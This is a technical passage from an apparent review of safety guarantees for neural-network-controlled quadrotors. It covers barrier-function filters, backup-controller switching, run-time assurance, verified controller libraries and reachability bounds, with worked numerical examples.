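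Under the tilt limit, a drone 2 m from the line can track at k = 5 only if its speed is below about 2.3 m/s, barely above the safe speed. So a designer who measures k in gentle flight and applies the theorem to a fast approach will get a wrong answer. The simplest remedy is a speed limit. A drone that follows the safe speed exactly brakes at a·v, so with a = 1, a limit of 2 m/s keeps this braking to at most 2 m/s² and leaves 1.6 m/s² for correcting errors.

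### A loop that does not anticipate the command

Exponential tracking also requires the inner layer to know how fast the safe speed is changing. The term a·v in the braking formula is a feedforward term, which adds the command's own rate of change to the feedback. Without wind, the velocity loop of the previous section is v′ = −k(v − c), and it has no such term. With the command c set to a·d, the distance obeys

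d″ + k d′ + k a d = 0

This equation oscillates unless k is at least 4a. With a = 1 and k = 2, a drone that starts at rest 2 m from the line has a tracking rate above the barrier rate and exactly meets the starting condition, since |e|/(k − a) is 2 m. Yet it crosses the line after 2.4 seconds and overshoots by about 9 cm, because the safe speed keeps falling as the drone approaches and the loop lags behind it. A designer who checks that k exceeds a, but not that the error decays exponentially, would approve this drone.

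Raising k to 4a removes the overshoot and also makes the set of states with v at most (k/2)d invariant, so a drone that starts in the set stays in it. On the edge of the set, any command no greater than a·d makes the loop brake at k(k/2 − a)d or harder. The drone needs to brake at (k²/4)d or harder to stay inside, and the loop guarantees this exactly when k ≥ 4a. The network can therefore hold its command steady, jump between extremes or react to the drone's speed, provided that something keeps the command at or below a·d at every moment.

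So the plain loop needs a tracking rate four times the barrier rate, but it doesn't need smooth commands. The result also holds under some more realistic conditions. With k = 5, a = 1 and commands of at most 2 m/s, the states in which v is at most 2 m/s and at most 1.4·d also form an invariant set. Staying in it never requires more than 2.8 m/s² of braking, which the drone can produce within its 20-degree tilt limit. Wind that accelerates the drone towards the wall by up to W = 1 m/s² requires an extra margin of W/(k·a), or 20 cm. With a tilt lag of 0.2 seconds, the drone still stays safe at these gains if it starts level and at rest and never reaches its tilt limit. But this analysis covers only one direction of motion in a linear model, and the published theorems that cover real quadrotor dynamics do restrict the commands.

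### Errors that never die out

In wind, tracking error does not decay to zero. Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, replace exponential decay with a weaker condition. They assume an energy-like function E of the vehicle's state such that

E ≥ ρ |e|²  and  E′ ≤ −λE + ι

The constant ι allows a lasting error, much as the gain does in input-to-state stability. In exchange, the command has to satisfy a stricter barrier condition. For a model whose velocity equals the command, it is

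h′ ≥ −a h + |∇h|²/ε

where ∇h is the slope of h and the designer chooses ε. A further term of the same kind covers any mismatch between the simple model and the vehicle's actual motion. For a quadrotor's position this mismatch is zero, because position always changes at the actual velocity.

The proof combines the two layers into one function, B = h − E/μ, where μ is another positive constant. Since E is never negative, h is non-negative wherever B is. If

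λ ≥ a + εμ/(4ρ)

then the set of states with B ≥ 0, slightly enlarged to allow for the lasting errors, is invariant. The vehicle also has to start where the tracking condition holds.

In the wall example, suppose E = e²/2 and k = 5. Squared errors decay twice as fast as the errors themselves, so λ = 10, and ρ = 1/2. The safe speed becomes a·d − 1/ε, so a smaller ε lowers it.

| ε | Reduction in safe speed | Where an exact follower stops | Largest μ | E/μ at 2 m and 5 m/s | Start allowed? |
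|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 m/s | 5 cm before the line | 0.9 | 5.2 m | No |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | 50 cm before the line | 9 | 0.7 m | Yes |

A small ε allows for a worse starting state but keeps the drone half a metre further from the wall. With ε = 2 and gusts of up to 1 m/s², the enlargement is only 2.5 cm, and the designer can move the line back by that amount. The enlargement shrinks as the barrier rate *a* increases. A low rate makes tracking easier but weakens the push back from the edge, so lasting disturbances carry the vehicle further.

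Cohen and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying around a cylindrical obstacle with an off-the-shelf tracking controller. The quadrotor avoided the obstacle with a = 0.5 and a = 1, but violated the constraint with a = 2 because its velocity error was too large. Changing ε had little effect. They also steered a hopping robot called ARCHER by joystick, without regard to the obstacles. With a = 0.4, the filtered commands kept h positive throughout, although the robot could not follow them exactly.

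These tests agree with the theorem's prediction that a lower a is safer for a fixed tracking controller. They are weaker evidence for any particular guarantee, because a designer often doesn't know λ. For a closed-source controller, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with very small a and ε and increasing them until performance is adequate. This is a sensible way to tune the system, but test results alone don't prove that it is safe.

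Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, try to estimate the missing number from data. They train a neural network to represent a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that falls as the tracking error decays, and use it to estimate the fastest decay rate that the robot's built-in velocity controller achieves. The data may contain violations of the decay condition, so they bound the violation rate statistically, and the safety condition they obtain is probabilistic. They tested the method on a UR5e robot arm. For a drone, the data would also have to cover wind, low batteries and the fast approaches in which the tilt limit takes effect.

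This approach requires the combined command law, network and filter together, to be locally Lipschitz, which means that a small change in position can change the command only in proportion. Standard neural networks satisfy this, but their slope can be steep. If the command changes by 3 m/s for every metre travelled, then at 2 m/s it changes at 6 m/s², and a plain velocity loop with k = 5 can lag behind it by 1.2 m/s. The function E measures the distance from one specific command law, so retraining the network gives the inner layer a different law to track, and the designer has to check λ again. A proof therefore stays valid under any change of weights only if the same slope limit holds for every network the designer might install.

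### A certificate for the quadrotor itself

The theorems above assume that a suitable tracking function exists. This is hard to show for a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Engineers call such a vehicle underactuated. *Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) constructs the function explicitly for a class of vehicles that includes the quadrotor. Vehicles in this class can turn freely, and their orientation affects their travel only by determining which way they can push.

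Their controller has four steps.

1. A safe velocity field assigns a velocity to every position in the safe set.
2. A controller for an imaginary point mass, which can push in any direction, computes the force needed to follow that field.
3. A function that they call a shape map converts the direction of the force into an orientation in which the real vehicle can produce it.
4. An attitude controller turns the vehicle towards that orientation, while the propellers supply the part of the force that lies along their present axis.

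The certificate subtracts a penalty for each kind of lag from the original barrier function h₀:

h = h₀ − (σ/2) |velocity error|² − η × (attitude error energy)

Here σ and η are positive weights. De Sa and Ames prove that, with suitable gains and weights, this h is a barrier function for the full quadrotor, so the vehicle never leaves the set where h ≥ 0. The barrier rate must not exceed either of two numbers, one set by how well the velocity controller performs and the other by how well the attitude controller performs. The simple condition that k exceeds a thus becomes two conditions, one for each layer.

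This removes the need to assume that the quadrotor can track the velocity field, but it requires demanding assumptions about the commands. De Sa and Ames assume that the velocity field is smooth. The attitude controller uses the angular velocity and angular acceleration of the desired orientation, which depend on the field's first three derivatives. A network built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, doesn't meet this assumption because its output is piecewise linear, with kinks. A network with smooth activation functions could, but the onboard computer would have to calculate those derivatives during flight, and large derivatives would make the certified set small.

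The safe set of positions must also be bounded, so the inside of a room qualifies but the open space in front of a single wall does not. The desired force must never be zero, and for the paper's shape map it must never point straight down, as it would if the controller commanded the drone to accelerate straight down faster than free fall. The analysis ignores wind and limits on thrust and torque, and the paper reports no simulations or flights. The approach at 5 m/s shows how much the missing thrust limit can matter.

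### Training on the simple model

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, apply the layered argument directly to a learned policy, with no filter. They train the policy by trial and error on a reduced-order model and deploy it on the full vehicle without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means here. For a quadrotor, the policy reads position and velocity and outputs a thrust and a desired attitude. The drone reaches that attitude instantly in the training model, but an inner loop has to turn it there in the full model.

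The guarantee is a probability. Suppose that the policy leaves the safe set with probability at most δ during a flight of fixed length in the training model. On the full model, the probability that it stays safe throughout is then at least

1 − δ − L (e₀ + bD) / (1 − p)

The numbers p and b describe the inner loop. At each time step, the expected attitude error is at most p times the previous error plus b times the expected change in the command, where p is below 1. The starting error is e₀, and D bounds the sum of the expected command changes over the flight. L measures how strongly an attitude error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

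Rabiei and colleagues derive the bound by comparing the two models one step at a time. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At each step, this distance is at most L times the expected tracking error. They then add up the distances over the flight. The errors form a geometric series, which gives the factor 1/(1 − p).

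They also assume that position and velocity don't affect how the drone rotates, that the two models agree whenever the actual attitude equals the commanded one, and that flights start from the same distribution of positions and velocities in both models. The policy can take any form and need not be smooth, but the total change in its commands must be small. A command that moves by one degree every 50 ms adds 20 degrees to D each second.

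The assumption about L is the weak point. Without random noise, two slightly different attitudes always lead to different next states, so the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is 1, however small the difference in attitude, and no finite L exists. With noise, L can still be large. Suppose that random gusts change the drone's velocity by about 5 cm/s in each 50 ms step. A one-degree attitude error near hover then shifts the expected velocity by 0.9 cm/s, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.07. Fifteen steps with such an error, less than a second of flight, reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. The bound gets worse in calmer air, even though the drone is easier to fly. Rabiei and colleagues say that their simulated quadrotor satisfies the assumption, but the equations they give for it contain no noise, and they don't calculate the bound for it.

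In their simulation, a 1 kg quadrotor flies in a vertical plane towards a goal 9 m along and 9 m up, and it must never go beyond 9 m along. The goal is therefore on the edge of the safe set, and any horizontal overshoot counts as a failure. The simulations covered inner-loop natural frequencies from 2 to 12 rad/s and damping ratios from 0.2 to 1, with 100 flights for each pair of values. Failures occurred only when the frequency was at most 5 rad/s and the damping ratio at most 0.6. Tracking error was also highest for slow, poorly damped loops. The rotorcraft described earlier had an attitude bandwidth of 5 to 10 rad/s, so a well-damped attitude loop of ordinary speed would have been fast enough here.

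If the flights count as independent samples, one hundred without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3%. The value of δ is also uncertain. Rabiei and colleagues set it to 0.025, but their training code compares it with the fraction of unsafe time steps, discounted slightly over time, whereas the theorem uses the expected number of unsafe steps. Without the discount, a fraction of 0.025 would allow five unsafe steps in every 200. To use the bound, a designer would have to measure the trained policy's failure rate on the simple model separately.

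Rabiei and colleagues leave strict limits on command variation to future work. A software rate limit would provide one, since a limit of 20 degrees per second caps D at 20 degrees for each second of flight. But the designer would have to train the policy with that limit in place, because otherwise δ would describe a different policy from the one used in flight.

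## Correcting, overriding or restricting the learned policy

A rate limit doesn't stop a network from flying a drone into a wall, so the drone still needs a component that can intervene. A safety filter changes the network's command only as much as is needed to keep the vehicle safe. A backup controller takes over only when the vehicle is about to enter a state from which recovery is no longer certain. Engineers can also restrict the network in advance by letting it choose only among control laws they have already verified.

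### The nearest safe command

Suppose the vehicle moves according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, and the policy asks for the input u_π. At each instant the filter solves

minimise |u − u_π|²  subject to  ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the constraint is h′, so this is the barrier condition of the previous section with the vehicle's actual input in it. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, which makes the problem a quadratic program, a kind that computers solve quickly and reliably. With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a formula, which Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give in a slightly more general form. Let

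η = ∇h·(f + g u_π) + αh

If η is at least zero, the policy's command already satisfies the constraint and passes through unchanged. If η is negative, the filter adds

−η gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|²

This correction points in the direction in which the input raises h fastest, and it is just large enough to satisfy the constraint.

Take the drone approaching a wall again, with d its distance to the line and v its speed towards it, and let u be its acceleration towards the line. With b = 3.6 m/s² for the braking that a 20-degree tilt allows, the natural barrier is the distance left over after a full stop:

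h = d − v²/(2b)

At d = 2 m, h is non-negative for speeds up to about 3.8 m/s. The rule from the previous section, a safe speed of a·d with a = 1 per second, allowed only 2 m/s at that distance. Differentiating h gives h′ = −v(1 + u/b), so the filter's constraint becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the filter requires full braking. Inside the set, α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 2 per second, a drone 2 m from the line can still accelerate at up to 1.6 m/s² if it is moving at 2 m/s, but must brake at 1.8 m/s² or harder if it is moving at 3 m/s. The filter can always find a command that satisfies the constraint within the set, because full braking makes h′ zero.

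The speed cap works only if the drone can brake at b. If wind pushes the drone towards the wall at 1 m/s², the net braking is 2.6 m/s², and a drone that starts to brake at 3.8 m/s from 2 m away crosses the line at 2 m/s. The designer has to calculate the cap from the braking that is certain to be available, which lowers it to 3.2 m/s in this wind. A 0.2-second delay before braking also lowers the cap, from 3.8 to 3.1 m/s in still air.

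### When no command satisfies the filter

Designers often leave the braking limit out of the barrier and add it to the quadratic program as a separate constraint. Rahmadiansah (2026) simulates such a filter in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*. The simulated drone flies at a fixed height among round obstacles at known positions, and its horizontal acceleration follows the command instantly. A conventional tracking controller supplies the commands, but the filter would treat a network's commands the same way.

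For each obstacle the barrier is h = |p − p₀|² − D², where p is the drone's position and p₀ the obstacle's centre. D is the sum of the obstacle's radius, 25 cm for the drone and a margin of 45 cm. Acceleration does not appear in h′, only in h″, so the filter applies the barrier condition twice. It defines ψ = h′ + α₁h and requires ψ′ ≥ −α₂ψ. If ψ and h start non-negative, then ψ stays non-negative, and so does h. With both rates at 2 per second, the requirement is

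h″ + 4h′ + 4h ≥ 0

which is linear in the acceleration. Control engineers call h a high-order control barrier function.

The reference path ran straight through the obstacles. Without the filter, the drone went 1.59 m inside the required boundary with one obstacle and 1.42 m inside with three. With the filter and a limit of 2.5 m/s² on each axis, its smallest clearance from the boundary was between zero and 1 mm. Rahmadiansah warns that this leaves little room for sensing errors or delays, though the boundary already includes the 45 cm margin. The detours raised the average tracking error from about 5 cm to 91 cm with one obstacle and 75 cm with three, which is unavoidable when the reference path is unsafe.

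Rahmadiansah then varied the acceleration limit in the course with three obstacles. The quadratic program always had a solution at limits of 0.75 m/s² and above. At 0.5 m/s², it had no solution at 352 of the recorded instants, about 16% of the flight, and the drone went 1.415 m inside the boundary, almost as deep as with no filter. The fallback probably contributed, because whenever the program had no solution, the simulation applied the original command, clipped to the acceleration limit, and the drone went back to following the unsafe path.

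The safety theorem assumes that a solution always exists, and Rahmadiansah states that the analysis does not prove this. The wall example shows how the assumption can fail even when the drone could easily stop. With h = d and both rates at 2 per second, the high-order condition becomes u ≤ 4(d − v). The table compares this condition with the barrier that includes the braking limit, for a drone 2 m from the line that can brake at 3.6 m/s².

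| Speed | Constant braking that stops at the line | Barrier d − v²/(2b), α = 2 | High-order condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | may accelerate at 1.6 m/s² | may not accelerate |
| 3 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | brake at 1.8 m/s² | brake at 4 m/s²: impossible |
| 3.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s² | brake at 3.0 m/s² | brake at 6 m/s²: impossible |

All of these states satisfy the theorem's starting conditions. At 3 m/s the drone can stop in time without using its full braking capacity, yet no available command satisfies the high-order condition. An empty set of solutions therefore means that the vehicle cannot produce the response the barrier requires, even though a collision may still be avoidable.

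The best solution is to build the input limits into the barrier, as d − v²/(2b) does. A designer who keeps the high-order form can cap the speed instead. The hardest braking this form requires anywhere in its safe set is 2v, so a speed limit of 1.8 m/s keeps braking within 3.6 m/s². With several obstacles, the acceleration that avoids one may lead towards another. Rahmadiansah points out that checking each obstacle separately is then not enough.

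### Correcting a learned policy's torques

*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) filters a learned policy whose network commands total thrust and three body torques. There is no attitude loop beneath the network, so the filter has to bound the tilt, as an inner layer would otherwise do. The filter changes only the torques.

The quadratic program has five linear constraints. Four keep the roll and pitch predicted for the next time step within ±60 degrees. The fifth makes a Lyapunov function of tilt error and body rate fall at a set rate. Torque has three components, so at most three independent constraints can fix the solution. The exact solver tries all 26 combinations of up to three constraints and keeps the feasible torque closest to the policy's. A faster solver approximates the answer by repeated correction. Speed matters because Cesareo and colleagues keep the filter running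 during training, on 4,096 simulated drones at once.

They compared several designs on the training trajectory, then again with a large initial position error that had not occurred in training.

| Design | Average sideways error, normal start | Largest roll, large initial error | Longest violation of the 60° limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 15.7 cm | 117° | 6 steps |
| Tilt limits only | 8.1 cm | 69° | 3 steps |
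| Lyapunov condition only | 12.7 cm | 180° | 27 steps |
| Both, approximate solver | 6.2 cm | 72° | 3 steps |
| Both, exact solver | 6.9 cm | 100° | 9 steps |

From normal starts, the exact solver kept roll within its limit throughout. The filtered networks also tracked the path much better than the unfiltered one. Cesareo and colleagues attribute the improvement to training, since the filter kept the simulated drones out of states from which they could learn nothing useful. The networks were just as accurate when the filter was switched off after training. But this test measured tracking error and reward, not tilt, so it doesn't show that the networks had learned to respect the limit.

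The filter with only a Lyapunov condition was worse than no filter. It enforced the condition by scaling down the policy's torque, and when the error was large the scale factor went to zero. The drones lost torque when they needed it most, and some turned upside down. Combining the constraints in one program avoids this, because the program can reduce the harmful part of the torque and keep the part that helps recovery.

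The exact solver's result is more troubling. Cesareo and colleagues report that roll reached 100 degrees, against a limit of 60, even though the solver's quadratic program had a solution in every test. The likely reason is that the program contains no torque limits, so its solution can be a torque that the motors cannot deliver. The tilt constraints also apply only one time step ahead. Suppose a drone rolls at 5 rad/s and its motors can slow the roll at 100 rad/s². It will roll about 7 degrees further before it stops, so a filter that reacts at 60 degrees is too late. The remedy is a barrier on tilt that includes the body rate and the available torque.

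All these results come from simulation. Cesareo and colleagues also say that their Lyapunov function always pulls the drone towards level flight, so the filter interferes needlessly when the task calls for a steady tilt.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a round obstacle lies between a drone and its goal, and the policy commands a velocity straight towards the goal. The filter removes the part of the command that would carry the drone into the obstacle. Where the path meets the obstacle head-on, the filter removes the whole command, and the drone hovers there until its battery runs out.

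Whether the drone stays trapped at the resting point depends on how it moves when it is slightly to one side. Suppose an obstacle of radius 1 m has its centre 2 m from the goal, and the policy's velocity command is −k₁ times the error along the line from goal to obstacle and −k₂ times the sideways error. Close to the resting point, the drone slides around the obstacle if k₂ is less than 3k₁. With equal gains, therefore, a small gust is enough to free it. If k₂ is greater than 3k₁, the sideways correction pulls the drone back to the resting point, so it gets stuck whenever it comes close.

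Chen and colleagues survey results showing that filters can also cause endless cycles and unbounded trajectories, even when the original controller would reach the goal from anywhere. With one round obstacle and a linear controller, no tuning can remove the resting point. At best, tuning leaves a single unstable one, from which almost every disturbance frees the vehicle.

They therefore tune the controller and the filter together. Their method simulates many filtered flights, penalises those that end far from the goal, and adjusts the controller's gains, the rate α and the weights used to measure the size of a correction. Every step of the search keeps the unfiltered controller stable. In a planar example with five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial design had three stable resting points away from the goal. After tuning, any resting points that remained away from the goal were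 unstable, and every sampled flight reached the goal. The filter enforced safety throughout, so the tuning could affect only progress towards the goal.

The result is encouraging but limited, because the simulated vehicle moved at exactly the commanded velocity under a linear controller, and sampled flights cannot rule out a small trap that none of them entered. A designer can train a neural network with the filter in the loop for the same purpose, as Cesareo and colleagues do, but this is not guaranteed to remove the traps. A designer can also add a planner that chooses a new route when the vehicle stops making progress.

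### Handing over to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one and switches between them instead of correcting commands. The untrusted controller drives while the state is in a recovery region, and a monitor switches to the trusted controller before the state can leave that region.

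The designer has to prove that the recovery region is safe throughout and invariant under the backup controller. A region defined by distance alone is not invariant. If the monitor switches half a metre from the line, a drone arriving at 3 m/s needs 1.25 m to stop and crosses the line even though the backup controller is flying it. Switching based on h = d − v²/(2b) works, because full braking keeps h from falling. Here d is the distance to the line, v is the speed towards it and b is the maximum braking deceleration.

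The monitor also has to act before h reaches zero, because it checks the state only at intervals. If it runs 50 times a second and the policy can accelerate at 3.6 m/s², the worst command at 3 m/s reduces h by 12 cm between checks. The monitor should therefore switch at that speed once h drops below 12 cm.

A backup controller can also avoid conflicts between obstacle constraints. The safe set contains all states from which the drone could brake to a stop in a straight line without touching anything. In still air, this set is invariant under braking because the remaining path is always part of the path that was already clear. The designer doesn't need a barrier function for each obstacle, and the backup has a valid command in every state of the set. However, this approach is conservative because it excludes states from which the drone could avoid a collision by swerving but not by braking.

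#### A quadrotor that learned to fly without crashing

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, computed the largest possible recovery region for a simple model and used it to protect a real quadrotor during learning. They treat safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the vehicle away from the limits, and a disturbance within known bounds tries to push it over them. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the vehicle will ever have if both sides play perfectly from state x. The switching rule is

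use the learned policy if V(x) > 0, otherwise use the safest action

The safest action is the one that raises V most against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues note that the nearest action that stops V from falling would be enough in theory, but they prefer the safest action because it leaves more room for error in the model.

They applied this to a quadrotor's vertical flight, with height and vertical speed as the two states. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m, and the model allowed an unknown acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² either way. The policy was a weighted sum of features of the state, not a neural network. All its weights started at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall when it was released in mid-air. At the edge of the recovery region the backup controller applied full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover just above the floor. After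 about 40 seconds the policy had learned to climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a reference that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 10 cm, all without the vehicle ever hitting the floor.

For several seconds early in the flight, control switched back and forth at the edge of the region. The backup pushed the vehicle just inside, the policy took over and let it sink, and the backup intervened again. This switching, called chattering, also slowed the learning, because data recorded under the backup's control contain little information about the effects of the policy's own commands. The usual remedy is to set two thresholds. In the wall example, the backup could take over when h falls to 12 cm and return control only when h exceeds 50 cm. The vehicle then spends longer under the backup, which reduces performance but doesn't weaken the proof. A filter is less prone to chattering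 because its correction normally grows gradually from zero.

Fisac and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong, by pointing a fan at a lighter quadrotor so that the airflow was strongest near the floor. The computed region no longer matched the real vehicle, and with the plain switching rule the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. They then added a monitor that compares measured accelerations with the model's bound and switches to the backup when the model appears unreliable. With this monitor, the quadrotor detected the airflow and stayed away from the floor.

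The monitor's formal guarantee is weaker than the original one. It covers only the present moment, when the computed safety value does not fall, with a stated probability. The monitor must also detect the disturbance before it is too strong to escape. Still, the monitor addresses a weakness that every method in this section shares, using measurements the vehicle already has.

Fisac and colleagues calculated V on a grid of states, which is easy in two dimensions but quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. In their experiment, a conventional controller therefore handled sideways motion and balance.

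#### Trusting the network inside the certified region

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) applies switching to a simulated race between two drones, with twelve states in all. The learned policy has to overtake an opponent before a gate and stay out of the opponent's downwash. When the policy is not in control, a model-based controller called MPPI takes over. MPPI simulates many random variations of a command sequence and combines them, giving more weight to those that score best.

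The arrangement resembles Simplex, but in Simplex the safety proof covers the backup controller, whereas Smith and colleagues certify the learned policy, by sampling, in part of the state space. Outside that part, the model-based controller tries to steer the system back in, and they state that no safety guarantee applies during this recovery. Recovery mode was active in 38% of a sample of 1,423 steps.

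The certificates are also loose. From 158 samples, Smith and colleagues obtain 99.9% confidence that no more than 10% of sampled cases are both unsafe and certified as safe. If the certified region covered a fifth of the cases, up to half of the certified ones could be unsafe. A second procedure enlarges the region during flight by testing states near its boundary, with a 10% limit on failures among the states it adds. These percentages apply to states drawn from the chosen sampling distributions, so they don't bound the probability of a crash in a race, where the controllers determine which states occur.

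Across 500 simulated starts, the combined system succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the model-based controller alone, or either kind of controller with a standard filter. This is good evidence that the certificates help to decide which controller to use, but it does not prove a recovery region. The system was also too slow, averaging 126 ms per decision on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, when the controller was supposed to act every 100 ms.

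#### What the aviation standard asks for

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International covers it in its standard practice F3269. The 2017 edition dealt with unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general.

The practice describes an architecture in which a complex function, which may be a neural network, operates alongside a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. When the monitor detects the approach of predefined limits, the switch gives control to a recovery function. The designer has to develop these protective parts, and the inputs they rely on, to the level of assurance the hazard requires, but the complex function does not have to reach that level.

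This matches the division of labour in Simplex and gives a manufacturer a recognised way to argue that an unverified network is acceptable. But the designer still has to establish a recovery region and show that the monitor triggers early enough. For the wall, that means justifying the values assumed for braking, delay and wind. A position sensor also becomes part of the protected system, because the monitor will switch at the wrong time if its distance reading is wrong. Smith and colleagues' design would not fit this architecture well, since its recovery mode has no guarantee of its own.

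### Choosing from a library of verified laws

In the most restrictive approach, engineers design a set of feedback laws in advance, and the network only selects which one to use at each moment. If every possible sequence of selections is safe, no command needs correcting in flight.

It is not enough for each law to be stable. Suppose a position error e obeys

e″ = −0.4e′ − ke

and the network can choose k = 1 or k = 4. With either value held fixed, the error swings back and forth and dies away. Now suppose the network chooses k = 1 whenever the drone moves away from its target and k = 4 whenever it returns. The weak pull lets the drone travel far, and the strong pull brings it back fast. Each time it passes the target it is about 28% faster than the time before, so the swings grow without limit.

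Each law has its own Lyapunov function, which decreases while that law is in use. But after a switch, the new law's function can start higher than it was when that law was last active. If a single function decreases under every law, the order of selection doesn't matter, and any set of states below a given value of that function is invariant for the whole library.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, use a library of this kind for a hovering quadrotor. In their proof, they give each law its own Lyapunov function and conclude that one set is invariant under every sequence of selections. This does not follow, as the example with two values of k shows. None of their simulated flights was unsafe, even with random selection, but 40 flights per selection method show only that each method's failure probability is below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

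Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, supply the missing condition. The controller first uses its model to cancel the quadrotor's nonlinear dynamics. The remaining tracking errors then follow a linear equation, z′ = A_i z plus a term from the reference trajectory, where the matrix A_i depends on the selected law. A computer searches for one positive definite matrix P, and another called Q, such that

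A_iᵀP + PA_i ≤ −Q  for every law i

The shared function is zᵀPz. If the reference is smooth enough, the errors can never leave a set where this function stays below a fixed value, whatever the network selects.

The library contains 81 laws, with three levels of responsiveness on each axis and three settings for yaw. The network picks a law every 0.1 seconds. Tsai and colleagues simulated 700 flights that started at up to 90% of the certified limit, including some in which the laws were picked at random, and all stayed within the limit. They also tried a library with a wider range of gains. Each of its laws was stable, but the search found no shared function for them. They note that another kind of proof might still cover this library.

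The guarantee covers the drone's deviation from a reference path, so it ensures the drone will avoid a wall only when the path stays far enough from that wall. It also assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits. Under those assumptions, the approach has an advantage over a filter because it doesn't rely on an optimisation that could fail to find a command.

The disadvantage is that the network has little room to improve performance. Compared with always using the middle law, learned selection reduced the average hover error from 13.3 to 10.9 mm and brought the drone to its target 9 milliseconds earlier. In a 2 m/s wind, learned selection met the arrival deadline in 82% of flights, while the fixed law met it in all of them. A wider library would give the network more choice, but the more the laws differ, the harder it is to find a function that decreases under all of them.

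Tsai and colleagues also tested conditions that the proof does not cover. With a sensing delay of 60 ms, the certified library kept every flight safe, while the uncertified one kept only 2% of flights safe. Some of the difference comes from the higher gains that the uncertified library allows, since high gains make a loop less tolerant of delay. Its responsiveness can reach 1.6 times the middle value, compared with 1.2 times in the certified library. In a fourth-order loop like this one, that multiplies the position gain by about 6.6 instead of 2.1. At 100 ms, neither library nor the single fixed law kept the drone safe.

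## How reachability analysis bounds a network-controlled vehicle

Reachability analysis works out what the vehicle will do under a particular network, whereas filters, backup controllers and verified libraries leave the network unexamined. The analysis covers a whole set of starting states at once, which no finite number of simulated flights can do. It produces a series of sets that together contain every state the vehicle can reach from them.

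### One update at a time

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) computes these sets one control update at a time. The steps below describe the procedure, with the held command written out as a separate step.

1. Take a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in at this update.
2. Bound the network's output over that whole set, after enlarging the set to allow for sensor noise.
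3. Hold the output constant until the next update.
4. Push the set through the vehicle's equations, allowing for every disturbance, to get a set that contains every possible state at the next update.
5. Compare the new set with the unsafe region, then go back to step 2.

If the first set contains every allowed starting state and each step is sound, every later set contains the true states. The vehicle is safe at every update if none of the sets touches the unsafe region. To cover the time between updates, the tool also has to bound the motion within each interval.

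When a reachable set touches the unsafe region, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) labels the result UNKNOWN. A search for counterexamples can sometimes resolve such a case by finding a state that violates the safety requirement. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of search before it attempts a proof.

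For a five-second flight with a 50 Hz policy, the tool has to bound the network's output 250 times, and any overestimate in one reachable set carries over to the next.

### Bounding the network

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic. The tool starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. This is fast and sound, but it ignores dependencies between neurons that share inputs. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) is always 1, because both inputs stay non-negative. Interval arithmetic gives the two neurons the ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2], so the computed range for their difference is [−1, 3].

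A method called CROWN bounds each neuron by two straight lines instead. If a ReLU's input z is never negative, the neuron is simply the line z, and if z is never positive, the neuron is zero. The difficult case is an input that ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number m. Li and colleagues give the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − ℓ)/(m − ℓ)

where the tool can choose any α between 0 and 1.

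Consider a controller with two neurons:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

Let x be a drone's position error in metres, between −1 and 1, and u the velocity it commands in metres per second. The formula simplifies to u = −x, but a verifier has only the two neurons to work with. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
−αx ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

The largest possible u combines the upper line of the first neuron with the lower line of the second, because the second is subtracted. The smallest possible u combines the other two lines. Together they give

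−(0.5 + α)x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −(0.5 + α)x + 0.5

With α = 0.5, the command lies within 0.5 m/s of −x.

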